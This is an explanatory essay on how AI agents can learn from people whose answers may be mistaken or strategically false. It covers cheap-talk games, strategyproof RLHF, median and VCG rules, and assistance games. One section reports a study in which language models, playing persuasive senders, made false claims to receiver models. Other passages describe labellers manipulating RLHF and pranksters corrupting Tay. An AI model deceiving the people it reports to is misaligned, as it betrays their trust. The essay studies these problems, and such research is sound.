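Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) use "I don't know" differently in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*. Their robot shows a person two ways of driving and asks which she prefers, then asks which feature, such as speed or distance from other cars, explains the preference. It predicts that she will say "I don't know" to the second question when all the features matter about equally, and takes this into account when choosing what to ask. If she does, the robot learns from her preference but not from her answer to the second question.

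This depends on the robot correctly predicting when people won't know the answer. The rule it uses doesn't account for someone who says "I don't know" because she is tired or wasn't watching the other cars. A robot that relies on the rule may avoid questions she could have answered and ask ones she can't.

Asking for a reason may also improve the first answer. From a pilot with a few users, Basu and colleagues estimated how often a person picks the better of two ways of driving when their rewards differ by half a unit. The estimate was 69% when the robot asks only for a preference and 94% when it also asks why. Part of the difference may come from the examples, because the method that asks why also chooses pairs that differ in few respects.

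### What a few lies cost

The methods described so far treat errors as random. In a puzzle posed separately by the mathematicians Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam, the errors can be deliberate. One player thinks of an object, and the other has to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. The first player may lie up to a fixed number of times and can choose the moments when a lie does the most damage.

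With no lies, 20 questions are enough to find one object in a million, because 20 answers can form 2^20 = 1,048,576 different sequences. Now allow one lie in *n* questions. For each object there are *n* + 1 possible sequences of answers, one with no lie and one for each question at which the lie could come. No sequence can belong to two objects, or the questioner couldn't tell them apart. With *N* objects, this requires

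2^*n* ≥ *N*(*n* + 1)

For a million objects, 24 questions are too few, since 2^24 is about 16.8 million and the right-hand side is 25 million. With 25 questions, the left-hand side is about 33.6 million and the right-hand side is 26 million, so the condition holds. Meeting this condition doesn't prove that a strategy exists, but Andrzej Pelc proved in 1987 that 25 questions are enough.

Protecting against one lie therefore takes five extra questions. An agent that simply asked every question twice, and a third time if the answers differed, could need 41 in total. Good strategies need fewer because they choose each question so that it also tests earlier answers. With only two objects, no such saving is possible, and the bound is three questions, the same as asking one question three times.

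The number of questions needed rises slowly if the number of lies stays small. The same kind of count gives a minimum of 29 questions for two lies. If the user instead errs at random in 15% of answers, each answer provides at most 0.39 bits of information, and the agent needs about 51 questions on average.

### What more questions cannot reveal

These question counts hold only if the number or rate of false answers stays within the assumed maximum, and one false belief can produce enough false answers to exceed it. For example, the manager who remembers her ten-day limit as fourteen days says no when the agent asks whether the limit is at most twelve days, and no again when it asks about thirteen. The game counts her one mistake as two lies, so a strategy built to survive one lie will return the wrong limit as certain.

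Repeating the same question can mislead the agent. When the 60%-accurate user in the A/B example says B, the probability of B is 0.39, and it stays there however often she repeats that answer from the same memory. An agent that treats three such replies as independent evidence arrives at 0.59 and switches to B.

An agent can work out a user's accuracy from her answers to A/B questions only if it already knows how often A is right. Suppose it has collected thousands of answers, and 62% of them were "A". A could have been right 62% of the time, with the user never making a mistake. A could also have been right 70% of the time with the user 80% accurate, or right 30% of the time with the user 20% accurate. All three explanations predict the same share of "A" answers, so collecting more answers of this kind won't distinguish between them.

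Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a more general result in 2018 about inferring what people want from what they do. Any behaviour is compatible with any set of preferences, given a suitable account of the person's mistakes. For example, someone who pursues a goal perfectly acts exactly like someone who wants the opposite and gets everything wrong. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because absurd explanations like the second can be as simple as the true one.

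Methods that learn reliability therefore rely on something besides the answers. Feng and colleagues use an answer key. Asmar and Kochenderfer's agent has its own sensors and the value of each action in each state, and it assumes that advisers range from random to good. It would treat an adviser who reliably recommended the worst action as random.

An agent can also check answers by comparing users, but this again requires assumptions. Suppose three users answer questions where A and B are equally likely to be right, and each pair agrees 68% of the time. If their errors are independent, the users are either all 80% accurate or all 20% accurate, and the agent can choose between these only by assuming that people are right more often than not. If the users all read the same outdated document, the agent can't tell from their agreement whether their answers are correct.

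Even if an agent can check answers perfectly, it needs many of them to learn how accurate a user is. After 100 checked answers from a user who is right 85% of the time, the agent can typically estimate her accuracy only as between about 78% and 92%. That range includes 80%, the point at which asking her stops being worthwhile.

A record of past accuracy is also a reliable guide only if the next answer is like the earlier ones. The manager may answer truthfully about 20 orders in which she has no interest and lie about the next, where her favourite supplier is bidding. A simple estimate, (right answers + 1) / (checked answers + 2), gives her accuracy as 95% just before that lie. Even if the agent discovers each lie after she tells it, the estimate is still 81% after four lies, so the agent will follow the fifth as well.

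Allowing for drift doesn't solve this, because in the model reliability changes at random rather than when someone would gain by lying. An agent could keep a separate record for orders in which the manager has a stake, much as Feng and colleagues' system tracks different kinds of question. It would need to be able to identify those orders and to have checked some of them before. If the manager knew about the record, she could also change when she lies.

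## What happens when one user gains from a false answer?

The manager can gain by lying about her delivery limit because the agent serves the company, while she wants her favourite supplier to win. The same conflict arises when an agent has to apply a rule or protect other people. An employee who wants a better hotel may tell an expenses agent that the cheaper ones were full. A doctor may overstate her patient's case to a scheduling agent because she cares more about that patient than about the others in the queue. In each case the user knows something the agent needs, and wants the agent to act differently from how it would if it knew the truth.

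### Exaggerating for a shared goal

If the user and the agent want exactly the same outcome, misleading the agent hurts the user too. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory, notes that there is then always an honest equilibrium, in which the user tells the truth and the agent believes it. In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. There is also always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the agent ignores the user, who therefore has no reason to say anything meaningful.

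Truthful answers also depend on the agent using them as the user expects. Suppose the purchasing agent corrects for faulty memories by averaging the manager's answer with the usual limit in old orders, eight days. Her real limit is ten days, and she has no favourite supplier. If she says ten, the agent works with nine and may pay extra for faster delivery. If she knows about the averaging, she says twelve, and the agent arrives at ten. This false answer produces the outcome that she and the company both want.

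This goes wrong if she misjudges the agent. If a new version takes her "twelve" at face value, the parts arrive two days late. Benavoli and colleagues concluded that a human has no incentive to lie to a robot whose only aim is to serve her preferences, but that also depends on the robot interpreting her answers as she intends. An agent that discounts answers to allow for honest mistakes gives accurate users a reason to overstate. Its designer can remove that reason by telling users how the agent will use their answers, or by having it use them as given. Neither step changes what a user says if she wants a different outcome.

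### Talk that costs nothing

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an informed person will reveal to someone whose goals differ from hers. Economists call this cheap talk, because sending a message takes no money or effort and the listener can't check it.

Suppose an agent hands out time on a company's computers and asks an engineer how many hours her project needs. The agent considers any number from 0 to 1,000 equally likely. The company wants the project to get exactly what it needs, and the engineer wants 100 hours more than that. Measured in thousands of hours, the need is a number θ between 0 and 1, the agent grants an amount *a*, and the losses are

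agent's loss = (*a* − θ)²

user's loss = (*a* − θ − *b*)²

where *b*, the user's bias, is 0.1.

If the agent accepts the engineer's figure as exact, she asks for 100 hours more than she needs. If it subtracts 100 from every request, she adds 200. She can offset any fixed correction this way and still get 100 extra hours, which gives the agent a reason to correct further, so no equilibrium exists in which she reveals her exact need.

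A vaguer answer can be believable. Suppose the engineer can say only "small" or "large", with the line between them at 300 hours. The agent grants 150 hours for "small", the average need of projects below the line, and 650 for "large". An engineer who needs exactly 300 hours wants 400, which is 250 away from both amounts, so either word suits her equally. Anyone who needs less prefers 150, and anyone who needs more prefers 650. For example, an engineer who needs 200 hours wants 300, which is closer to 150 than to 650.

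The agent's expected loss is the chance that the need falls in each interval times the variance within it, summed over the intervals. An interval of length ℓ contributes ℓ × ℓ²/12, so the total is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. Without any message, the agent would grant everyone 500 hours and lose 1/12, or about 0.083. The message also benefits the engineer, whose expected loss is always the agent's plus *b*² and so falls from 0.093 to 0.041.

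In this version of the game, each interval must be 4*b* longer than the one below it (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, *Truthful AI Advisors*, 2026). With *b* = 0.1, only two intervals fit, because a second and third would have to exceed the first by 0.4 and 0.8, which already add up to more than 1. With *b* = 0.01, seven fit. When *b* is 0.25 or more, only one fits, so the engineer conveys nothing. Sobel and Crawford prove that equilibrium messages take this interval form under much more general assumptions.

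A user who gains from a false answer can still give exact, truthful ones if the true value has only a few widely spaced possibilities. Suppose a delivery limit is always 7, 14, 21 or 28 days, and the manager would like the parts three days before she needs them. If her limit is 14 days, her ideal is 11. Telling the truth gives her a date three days later than her ideal, while claiming 7 gives her one four days earlier, so she tells the truth. If she wanted the parts four days early, claiming 7 would serve her better. Wolitzky points out that this depends on the user being unable to shade her answer slightly. Giving the engineer a list of round numbers to choose from would not have the same effect, because the true need can fall anywhere between them and an engineer close to a boundary would round up.

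### When trust beats suspicion

An agent that takes the engineer's answers at face value does better than one that interprets them warily. She asks for 100 hours more than she needs and the trusting agent grants the request, so its error is always 100 hours. Its loss is *b*² = 0.01, a third of the wary agent's. The wary agent accounts for her bias, so it doesn't over-allocate on average, but it can't distinguish a project that needs 350 hours from one that needs 950.

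When the agent trusts the engineer in this case, it delegates the decision to her and carries it out. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) finds that a principal in a firm does better to delegate a decision to a better-informed subordinate than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict between their interests is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

The table gives the agent's expected loss for several biases. An agent that ignores the user loses 0.083 whatever the bias. The last column adds a rule that the engineer can get at most 1,000 hours minus her bias.

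| User's bias in hours | Messages in the best equilibrium | Loss with wary interpretation | Loss at face value | Loss at face value with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 250 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| 300 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

For small biases, an agent that interprets answers warily loses about *b*/3, so halving the bias only halves the loss. If the agent takes answers at face value, halving the bias cuts the loss to a quarter. Trusting the answers this way becomes worse than ignoring the user once *b* exceeds about 0.29, the standard deviation of the need. This is the agent's typical error when it grants everyone 500 hours.

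The more the agent already knows, the less bias it should tolerate. Suppose it knows that the project needs between 400 and 600 hours. If it grants 500 without asking, it will typically be off by only 58 hours, so following an engineer who adds 100 is worse than not asking her. Honest mistakes also reduce the amount of bias it should tolerate. If her estimates are typically off by 200 hours in either direction, on top of the 100 she adds, the loss from taking her answer at face value rises from 0.01 to 0.05.

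These gains require the agent to stick to its rule. When the engineer reports "600", the agent can infer that she needs 500, and granting 500 would then serve its objective better. Wolitzky distinguishes cheap talk, where the listener can't commit to a rule in advance, from delegation, where it can't reconsider. A program with fixed code may keep such a commitment more easily than a human boss would, but an agent that keeps learning how far to trust its user won't keep it. Once it has learned to subtract 100 hours, its loss drops to zero until the engineer notices and adds 200. If each side keeps adjusting to the other, her exact figures no longer reveal her need, and the best they can settle on is the two-message equilibrium. Learning a user's bias is therefore useful when the bias is a habit, but it can backfire if the user is exaggerating strategically.

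A ceiling improves on plain trust without affecting most requests. With a ceiling of 900 hours, an engineer who needs 850 gets 900 instead of 950, and only projects that need more than 900 get too few hours. In this example, trust with the right ceiling works better than ignoring the user for any bias below 500 hours. The agent has to set the ceiling before it sees the requests. Dessein finds that a principal who instead reviews each request and can veto those that look too high is typically worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. This is probably because users then choose their requests to get past the veto.

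Delegation is also harder to justify when a third party carries the messages. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* studies a minister who hears from a junior official through a senior one with the opposite bias. The senior official filters what the junior says, and for some degrees of conflict the minister does better this way than by delegating. A neutral go-between can also help. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) find that it should add noise to the messages it passes on, and that direct talk does equally well only if the conflict is small.

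Some users want the same thing whatever the truth is, like the user who always says B. If the engineer always wants as many hours as possible, asking how many she needs is pointless, but asking her to compare two projects may be useful. Wolitzky describes a seller who wants the buyer to buy either of two products. Each product's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and so is the value of keeping the money. The buyer learns nothing from "this product is good" and buys half the time. If the seller says which product is better, the buyer expects that one to be worth 2/3 and buys it two thirds of the time. The seller has no reason to lie about the ranking because either sale pays the same, but a slightly higher commission on one product would make the ranking worthless.

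### Answers the agent can check

This changes if the engineer can back up her answer with evidence, such as usage logs that she can withhold but not fake. Suppose she always wants more hours. If nobody shows logs, the agent grants everyone 500, so engineers who need more than 500 show theirs. Those who don't now need 250 on average, so the agent grants them 250, and everyone who needs more than that has a reason to show logs too. This continues until the agent grants no hours without logs and everyone shows them. Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described it in 1981.

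Unravelling stops early if some users have no evidence to show. If half the engineers have no logs, the agent can't assume that an engineer who shows none is hiding a low need. It ends up granting 414 hours to anyone who shows no logs. Engineers whose logs show a need below 414 hours then pretend to have no logs, and engineers without logs get 414 hours even if they need 900.

An agent can also check claims itself and penalise false ones. Suppose a successful lie is worth *g* to the user, the agent checks with probability *p*, and a user it catches gains nothing and incurs a penalty *f*. Lying benefits the user only if (1 − *p*)*g* is greater than *pf*. With a penalty four times the gain, checking one claim in five is enough to deter lying. This also requires the agent to commit to checking, because once users stop lying the checks find nothing, and an agent trying to save money would drop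 them.

A user may be reluctant to lie, out of guilt or because inventing a justification takes effort. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places this case between cheap talk, where a user can say anything, and disclosure, where she can withhold but not lie. Suppose the engineer's loss also includes the square of her exaggeration. If the agent uses her figure unchanged, she adds only 50 hours, because more would feel too dishonest. If it subtracts 50, she adds 75, and if it subtracts 75, she adds 87.5. These changes shrink and approach a point where she adds 100 hours and the agent subtracts 100, so it learns her exact need and loses nothing. If she didn't mind lying, she would cancel out every correction. So an agent gains by correcting for exaggeration when users are reluctant enough to lie and nothing limits what they can claim, whereas under cheap talk it did better to trust a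 mildly biased user.

### Language models that can pay for checks

In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) tested language models in a game called MixTalk. One model, the sender, plays a job applicant, an insurance claimant or a used-car seller, and another, the receiver, plays the assessor. The receiver can check some claims but not others. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts about the case, each scored from 0 to 4, and chooses which to state. It does best when the receiver's estimates are accurate for some facts and high for others. Each claim slightly lowers the sender's payoff.

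The receiver can check half of the facts, but it has a limited number of checks and pays for each. Some checks are unreliable, but if a fully reliable one contradicts a claim, the sender loses its whole persuasion reward for that round. Both models are given these rules and each other's incentives. Every pair of models played 90 rounds in each version.

The table shows results for the 12-fact version. The false-claim columns measure how far a sender's claims were from the truth, weighted by their importance.

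| Model | Payoff as sender | False claims, checkable | False claims, uncheckable | Payoff as receiver | Accuracy as receiver | Spent on checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.83 | 1.03 |
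| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.33 |

A receiver's payoff is roughly its accuracy minus its checking costs. All five models judged the facts about equally well, so their payoffs differed mostly because of those costs. GPT-4.1-mini did worst because it checked far too much, not because senders fooled it more often. Mahmud and colleagues improved Grok by telling it how often the best receivers had checked each claim and limiting its spending accordingly. With 24 facts, its checking costs fell by 18.7% and its payoff rose by 6.5%. With 12 facts, its payoff rose by less than 1%.

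Lying gave senders only a modest advantage. GPT-4.1-mini told no lies and left out about half of the facts, yet it earned 0.47, compared with 0.53 for the best sender. Kimi's bold lies worked less well with 24 facts, where receivers caught them more often. Suspicion also hurt honest senders, since GPT-5-mini, the receiver with the highest payoff, was also the most likely to reject true claims.

To test the effect of checking, Mahmud and colleagues had Grok send claims to GPT-5-mini under two other sets of rules. When claims were free and the receiver couldn't check anything, Grok lied much more and the receiver became less accurate. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about every fact Grok mentioned, Grok almost stopped lying about facts but left out the unfavourable ones. The receiver was most accurate under these rules. Checks that make false statements unprofitable can therefore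 still leave an agent with true but selective answers.

The game shows how models act as senders when prompted to maximise their own payoff and be persuasive. It doesn't measure how often they, or people, would lie without those instructions.

### Steering a system that learns

Users also answer through what they do. A music service treats each track a user plays or skips as information about what she wants, and a user who understands this can choose what to play or skip for its effect on later recommendations. Shirali (2025) works out the burden this places on her in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*.

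In his model, a deliberate part of the user's mind decides whether to play a track, and an impulsive part decides how long she listens. The service recommends whatever keeps her listening longest. Suppose she is working, and calm music is worth 10 to her. Her favourite singer is worth only 8 because the songs distract her, but she listens to them for twice as long. If she plays everything, the service keeps recommending the singer.

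To steer it, she has to refuse the singer, losing 8 now in order to get 10 instead of 8 from every later recommendation. Her refusal is a kind of exaggeration, because she treats something worth 8 as if it were worthless. If she values each future reward at a fraction γ of the one before it, refusing pays only when γ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which measures how far ahead she has to look. The minimum is

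*r*(calm) / (*r*(calm) − *r*(singer))

where *r* is the value of each kind of music to her. In this example it is 5 recommendations. If the singer were worth 9, it would be 10. A user who looks less far ahead accepts the singer every time, and the service ends up shaping her listening to suit its own goal.

The threshold applies when most of the service's users want the singer. If enough users want calm music and refuse the singer, the service recommends calm music from the start.

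A button for showing disinterest makes steering easier, even though clicking it is a nuisance. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) discusses the general principle that people can sometimes convey more by visibly giving something up. If a click lowers the user's payoff by 1, the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.5. The service can now learn what she wants from the click, so she can still play almost half of the singer's tracks instead of refusing them all.

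Shirali's results are purely theoretical and assume that users know what each item is worth to them and that the service already knows how each type of user behaves. He cites work by Haupt and colleagues as empirical support for the idea that real users exaggerate how they differ from others. A service that treated such behaviour as truthful would conclude that this user dislikes the singer, and might stop recommending the songs to her when she isn't working.

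### Language models that answer for someone

If the engineer lets her own assistant reply to the agent that hands out computing time, a language model chooses the answer. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight models in that position, using the cheap-talk game with biases of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. They told the models the true state and both sides' payoffs, asked for a short message, and collected 39,569 responses.

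In most cases the models stated the true number plus their bias, rather than becoming vague as the theory predicts. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reported numbers were within 0.002 of that sum. At a bias of 0.12, the messages scored an average of 0.82 on a scale from 0 (they reveal nothing) to 1 (they reveal everything), compared with 0.18 in the most informative equilibrium. Telling the models to maximise their payoff instead of being honest made almost no difference.

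If an agent takes answers at face value, a user's best strategy is to report the truth plus their bias. The receiver in this study, however, was a statistical program that afterwards learned from the messages which state each number indicated. It subtracted the bias, so the senders gained nothing by exaggerating.

Some of the models could produce the vaguer messages when prompted. After being told how many intervals the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20–99% of their messages, while the other four almost never did. The prompt raised the sender's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias, because the program had already adapted to whatever the sender did. Vagueness didn't benefit the sender in this test, so the results can't show whether models would remain this open when it does.

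The study also provides little evidence about people who answer for themselves. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people revealed less as their interests diverged from the listener's, but often still more than the theory predicts. A wary agent may therefore lose less than 0.031 with human users, which would narrow the advantage of taking their answers at face value.

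## What happens when several people try to sway one system?

Suppose five people share an assistant that writes them a daily briefing, and each tells it how many pages they want. They prefer 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9 pages. If the assistant averages honest answers, the briefing has 4.6 pages. The person who wants 9 can get it by asking for 31, which raises the average to 45/5 = 9. If the assistant instead takes the median, the middle answer once all five are in order, the briefing has 4 pages whether she says 9 or 31. She can change the result only by asking for fewer than 4 pages, which makes the briefing shorter.

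In the cheap-talk game, the engineer exaggerated because the agent served the company. This assistant's only goal is to please its users, but they still have a reason to lie because they disagree with one another.

Under averaging, the others can exaggerate too. If answers must be between 0 and 10, there is an equilibrium in which the people who want 2, 3 and 4 pages all say 0 and the other two say 10. The average is 4, which is a reasonable length, but every answer is false. A designer who kept these answers as a record of preferences would conclude that three people want no briefing at all.

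In this example, total dissatisfaction is only slightly higher at the median than at the average of the honest answers. If each person's dissatisfaction is the squared difference between the briefing's length and the length they want, the total is 29.2 at that average, 31 at the median and 126 at 9 pages. But the median protects only against false answers, and the last person could still move it to 9 by adding four fake accounts that all ask for 9 pages.

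### Why most rules reward lying

Few rules are as safe from misreporting as the median. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved this in the 1970s for rules that pick one option from people's rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and people may hold any ranking, then either the rule is a dictatorship, where one fixed person always gets their favourite, or someone can sometimes gain by reporting a false ranking. With only two options, a simple majority vote is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can ever gain by misreporting.

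The median is not a dictatorship and allows many outcomes, but the theorem doesn't apply here because the people in the example can't hold just any ranking. Their preferences are single-peaked, meaning each person has a favourite length and likes a briefing less the further it is from that length in either direction. Suppose instead that the last person wants 9 pages but finds a half-finished briefing worse than a very short one, so she prefers 3 pages to 4. She can then lower the median to 3 by asking for 0.

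If the assistant instead draws one of the five people at random and follows that person's answer, nobody gains by lying. But the expected total dissatisfaction is then 58.4, twice as much as when the assistant follows the average of everyone's honest answers.

### How one person can mislead a trained model

Developers face the same problem when they train a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human labellers compare pairs of responses, a program uses their choices to estimate how much reward each response deserves, and the model learns to produce responses with high rewards. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites a finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues that this training in effect uses a voting rule called the Borda count when labellers differ in ways the data doesn't record.

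In a Borda count with three options, a person's favourite gets two points, their second choice one and their last choice none. Suppose three labellers rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. Response A wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who prefer B falsely rank A last, A drops to 6 points and B wins.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study how much damage such labellers can do. In their model, each of *k* labellers compares *n* pairs of responses that the designer chose. Each labeller's reward for a response is a weighted sum of its measurable features, such as brevity and caution. Labellers choose by the same formula as Asmar and Kochenderfer's advisers, with λ = 1, so they pick the better response more consistently when the rewards are further apart. A strategic labeller answers as if her weights were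 different, but judges the trained model by her real weights. The designer wants the model with the highest average reward across all labellers.

One of their examples has two labellers and two features, which could be brevity and caution. The first labeller cares only about brevity and the second only about caution, each with a weight of 1. Response A scores 0.5 on both features, and response B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on caution. If both labellers are honest, A has a total reward of 1 and B has 0.75, so training favours A and the first labeller gets a reward of 0.5. If she pretends to dislike caution, with a weight of −1, A's reported total falls to 0.5 and training favours B. She now gets 0.75 and the second labeller gets nothing. If the second labeller retaliates by pretending to dislike brevity, also with a weight of −1, both reported totals are zero and the data no longer favours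 either response.

One labeller can do far more damage when the others' preferences are weaker than the strongest the method allows. Suppose ten labellers each value response A at 0.99 and response B at 0, while an eleventh values B at 0.1 and A at 0. B also has a lot of a feature that nobody cares about, but the eleventh labeller claims to care about that feature ten times as strongly as the others care about theirs. The reported totals are then 9.90 for A and 9.95 for B, so training favours B, and the true total falls from 9.9 to 0.1.

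This works because the training method accepts the reported strength of each preference, which labellers convey by how consistently they choose. A designer could give every labeller the same overall strength, but this would also hide real differences in how much people care. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), if labellers can change the direction of their choices but not the consistency, RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule that decides each issue by a separate vote.

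### The price of guaranteed honesty

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method does *k* times worse than the best policy, where *k* is the number of labellers. Suppose ten labellers each have a different favourite response, worth 1 to that labeller and almost nothing to the others. They all have the same second favourite, worth 0.99 to each. The shared second favourite has a total value of 9.9, about ten times the total value of any one labeller's favourite.

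By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method that doesn't use chance must either always follow the same labeller, which gives a total of about 1, or always choose between the same two responses, even if nobody likes either. Choosing at random among such methods doesn't avoid the loss. Collecting more comparisons doesn't either, because the loss remains even if the designer estimates every reported preference perfectly.

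Strategyproof methods often do much better than this, as the median did with the five readers. But to guarantee a better result, a designer has to assume limits on what people want or accept some incentive to lie. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) accepts some incentive to lie. It assumes that each group wants the model to give the group's favourite response as often as possible. Under its training method, a group does best to name its true favourite and can gain only a limited amount by misreporting the rest of its ranking.

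### A separate median for each feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues combine both courses in a method they call the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate. It works as follows:

1. For each labeller, the program finds the feature weights that best explain her choices, along with a range of other weights that fit almost as well.
2. For each feature, it takes the median weight across labellers. It considers every combination of weights in the ranges, which gives a set of possible medians.
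3. It scores each policy by its lowest value under any of these medians, and chooses the policy with the highest score.

This works best if the model can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. Kleine Buening and colleagues formalize this by requiring that the average features of all possible policies fill a box, or hyperrectangle. Each feature then becomes a separate choice between more and less. If most labellers want more caution, the median weight on caution is positive, and someone who wants less can't make it negative by exaggerating their dislike of it.

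The method can fail if features depend on each other. For responses A and B from the earlier example, suppose three labellers' weights on brevity and caution are (1, 0.4), (3, 2) and (0.5, 0.6). The median weights are 1 and 0.6, so A wins with a score of 0.8 to B's 0.75. The first labeller slightly prefers B. If she claims a weight of 3 on brevity, the median brevity weight rises to 3 and B wins. Real responses often involve this trade-off, since adding a warning also makes an answer longer.

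Even if the features are independent, labellers can gain a little by lying because the program has to estimate their weights. Someone who mildly likes caution might seem to dislike it after a few noisy choices, and she can prevent this by exaggerating. The most she can gain is proportional to

κ√(*d*/*n*)

where *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of comparisons per labeller and κ measures how well those comparisons cover the possible policies. With four times as many comparisons, the limit halves. If a labeller never sees two responses that differ in caution, κ becomes very large. Guarantees for learning from a fixed set of data usually need good coverage only of the best policy. Here the comparisons must cover every possible policy, because a lie could lead to any of them.

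Leaving aside constants and coverage, the policy falls short of the best possible one by at most about √(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*). The first term falls as more labellers take part, but the second rises unless each labeller also makes more comparisons. If the number of labellers doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same.

The first term also depends on the median weight approaching the average as the number of labellers grows. This happens if weights are spread evenly around the average, but not if a minority cares much more than everyone else. Suppose 60% of labellers slightly dislike caution, with a weight of −0.1, and 40% strongly want it, with a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.34 but the median is −0.1, so the method would reduce caution however many labellers took part, even though more caution would give a higher average reward.

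### Learning from work that is costly to fake

A system can also infer preferences from what people do. The robot in the off-switch game served one human whose preferences it didn't know. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends such "assistance games" to a robot that serves several people and tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs.

Some common learning methods make the robot match the average of what people demonstrate. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a second paper with the same main title, show that a computer can quickly find the most effective false demonstration. The person should aim for

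(number of people × what she wants) − (sum of what the others demonstrate)

For the briefing, this gives 5 × 9 − 14 = 31, the same lie as before.

But to give a false demonstration, a person may have to do a task she values less. Suppose employees choose their own tasks in the morning, and a robot uses what it sees to pick one task to do in the afternoon. One employee values three possible tasks at 10, 8 and 0. If she works on her favourite, the robot will pick the task she values at 0. If she works on her second choice, the robot will pick that task too. Faking therefore lowers the value of her morning's work by 2 and raises the value of the robot's work by 8. If her own work counts β times as much to her as the robot's, she gains from faking only when β is below 4.

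Fickinger and colleagues call a game "collegial" if people get a large enough share of their reward from their own work. When payoffs are whole numbers up to a maximum *M*, a β greater than *M* ensures that people can't gain by faking, whatever rule the robot uses to combine their preferences. When payoffs can be any value, the same guarantee requires β to exceed *M* divided by the smallest gap between a person's best option and her next best. For the employee, this threshold is 10/2 = 5, slightly more than she needs.

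Smaller values of β still help. Fickinger and colleagues consider three people voting on three options, with ties broken at random. Each person's values for the options add up to 1. If the other two vote for a person's second and third choices, her honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average. She gains by voting for her second choice instead if it is worth more than 1/3 to her, which is true for a third of all possible sets of values. If she also receives the value of the option she votes for (β = 1), the proportion of sets where she gains by doing this falls to a ninth. In a simulation where a robot learned from two people's routes across a grid, the strategic person became honest only once β was above about 100.

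Fickinger and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. In less than a day, pranksters taught it to make racist remarks. The researchers argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks have consequences for the writer. A purchasing agent could similarly look at what departments buy with their own budgets instead of asking what they want from a shared one.

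People who act honestly may still reveal too little about their preferences. If one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option has the highest total, but neither will demonstrate it because each prefers another option. Fickinger and colleagues suggest rewarding people only for actions they haven't chosen before, so that each gradually reveals a full ranking. With this rule, in the worst case, the best option's total value exceeds the robot's average result by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of options.

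### Charging people for their effect on others

Payments can give people a reason to be honest when their own work doesn't. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that trains one language model for several groups, such as the departments of a firm. Each group reports its size and a reward model of its preferences. Training maximises the groups' total reward, weighted by size, minus a penalty for changing the original model too much. Without payments, a group can usually gain by understating how much it values the responses it likes least.

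Sun and colleagues adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, a classic rule from auction theory. Each group pays the amount by which its participation reduces what the others get. The table shows an example with two possible models and values in thousands of dollars, leaving out the penalty for changing the original model.

| Department | Value of model A | Value of model B | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
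| Legal | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Sales | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Support | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The company chooses A, which has a total value of 10, compared with 9 for B. Without Legal, the other two would have got B, worth 9 to them, so Legal pays 9 and gains 1. If Sales claimed that B was worth 8 to it, the company would choose B. Sales would then pay 7, because the others would get B, worth 3 to them, instead of A, worth 10. Since B is really worth 6 to Sales, it would lose 1 by lying.

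Two departments can defeat the rule together. If Sales and Support both claim that B is worth 20, the company chooses B. It would still have chosen B with only one of those claims, so neither department pays anything.

Calculating a payment exactly requires training another model without that group, so ten groups need ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two approximations that need less computation. The company can reuse models saved during the main training run, but this no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Or it can stop the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but may leave the company owing a group money. They also show that small errors in measuring preferences create only a small incentive to lie. If no score is off by more than ε, a group of *w* people can gain at most 2*w*ε by lying.

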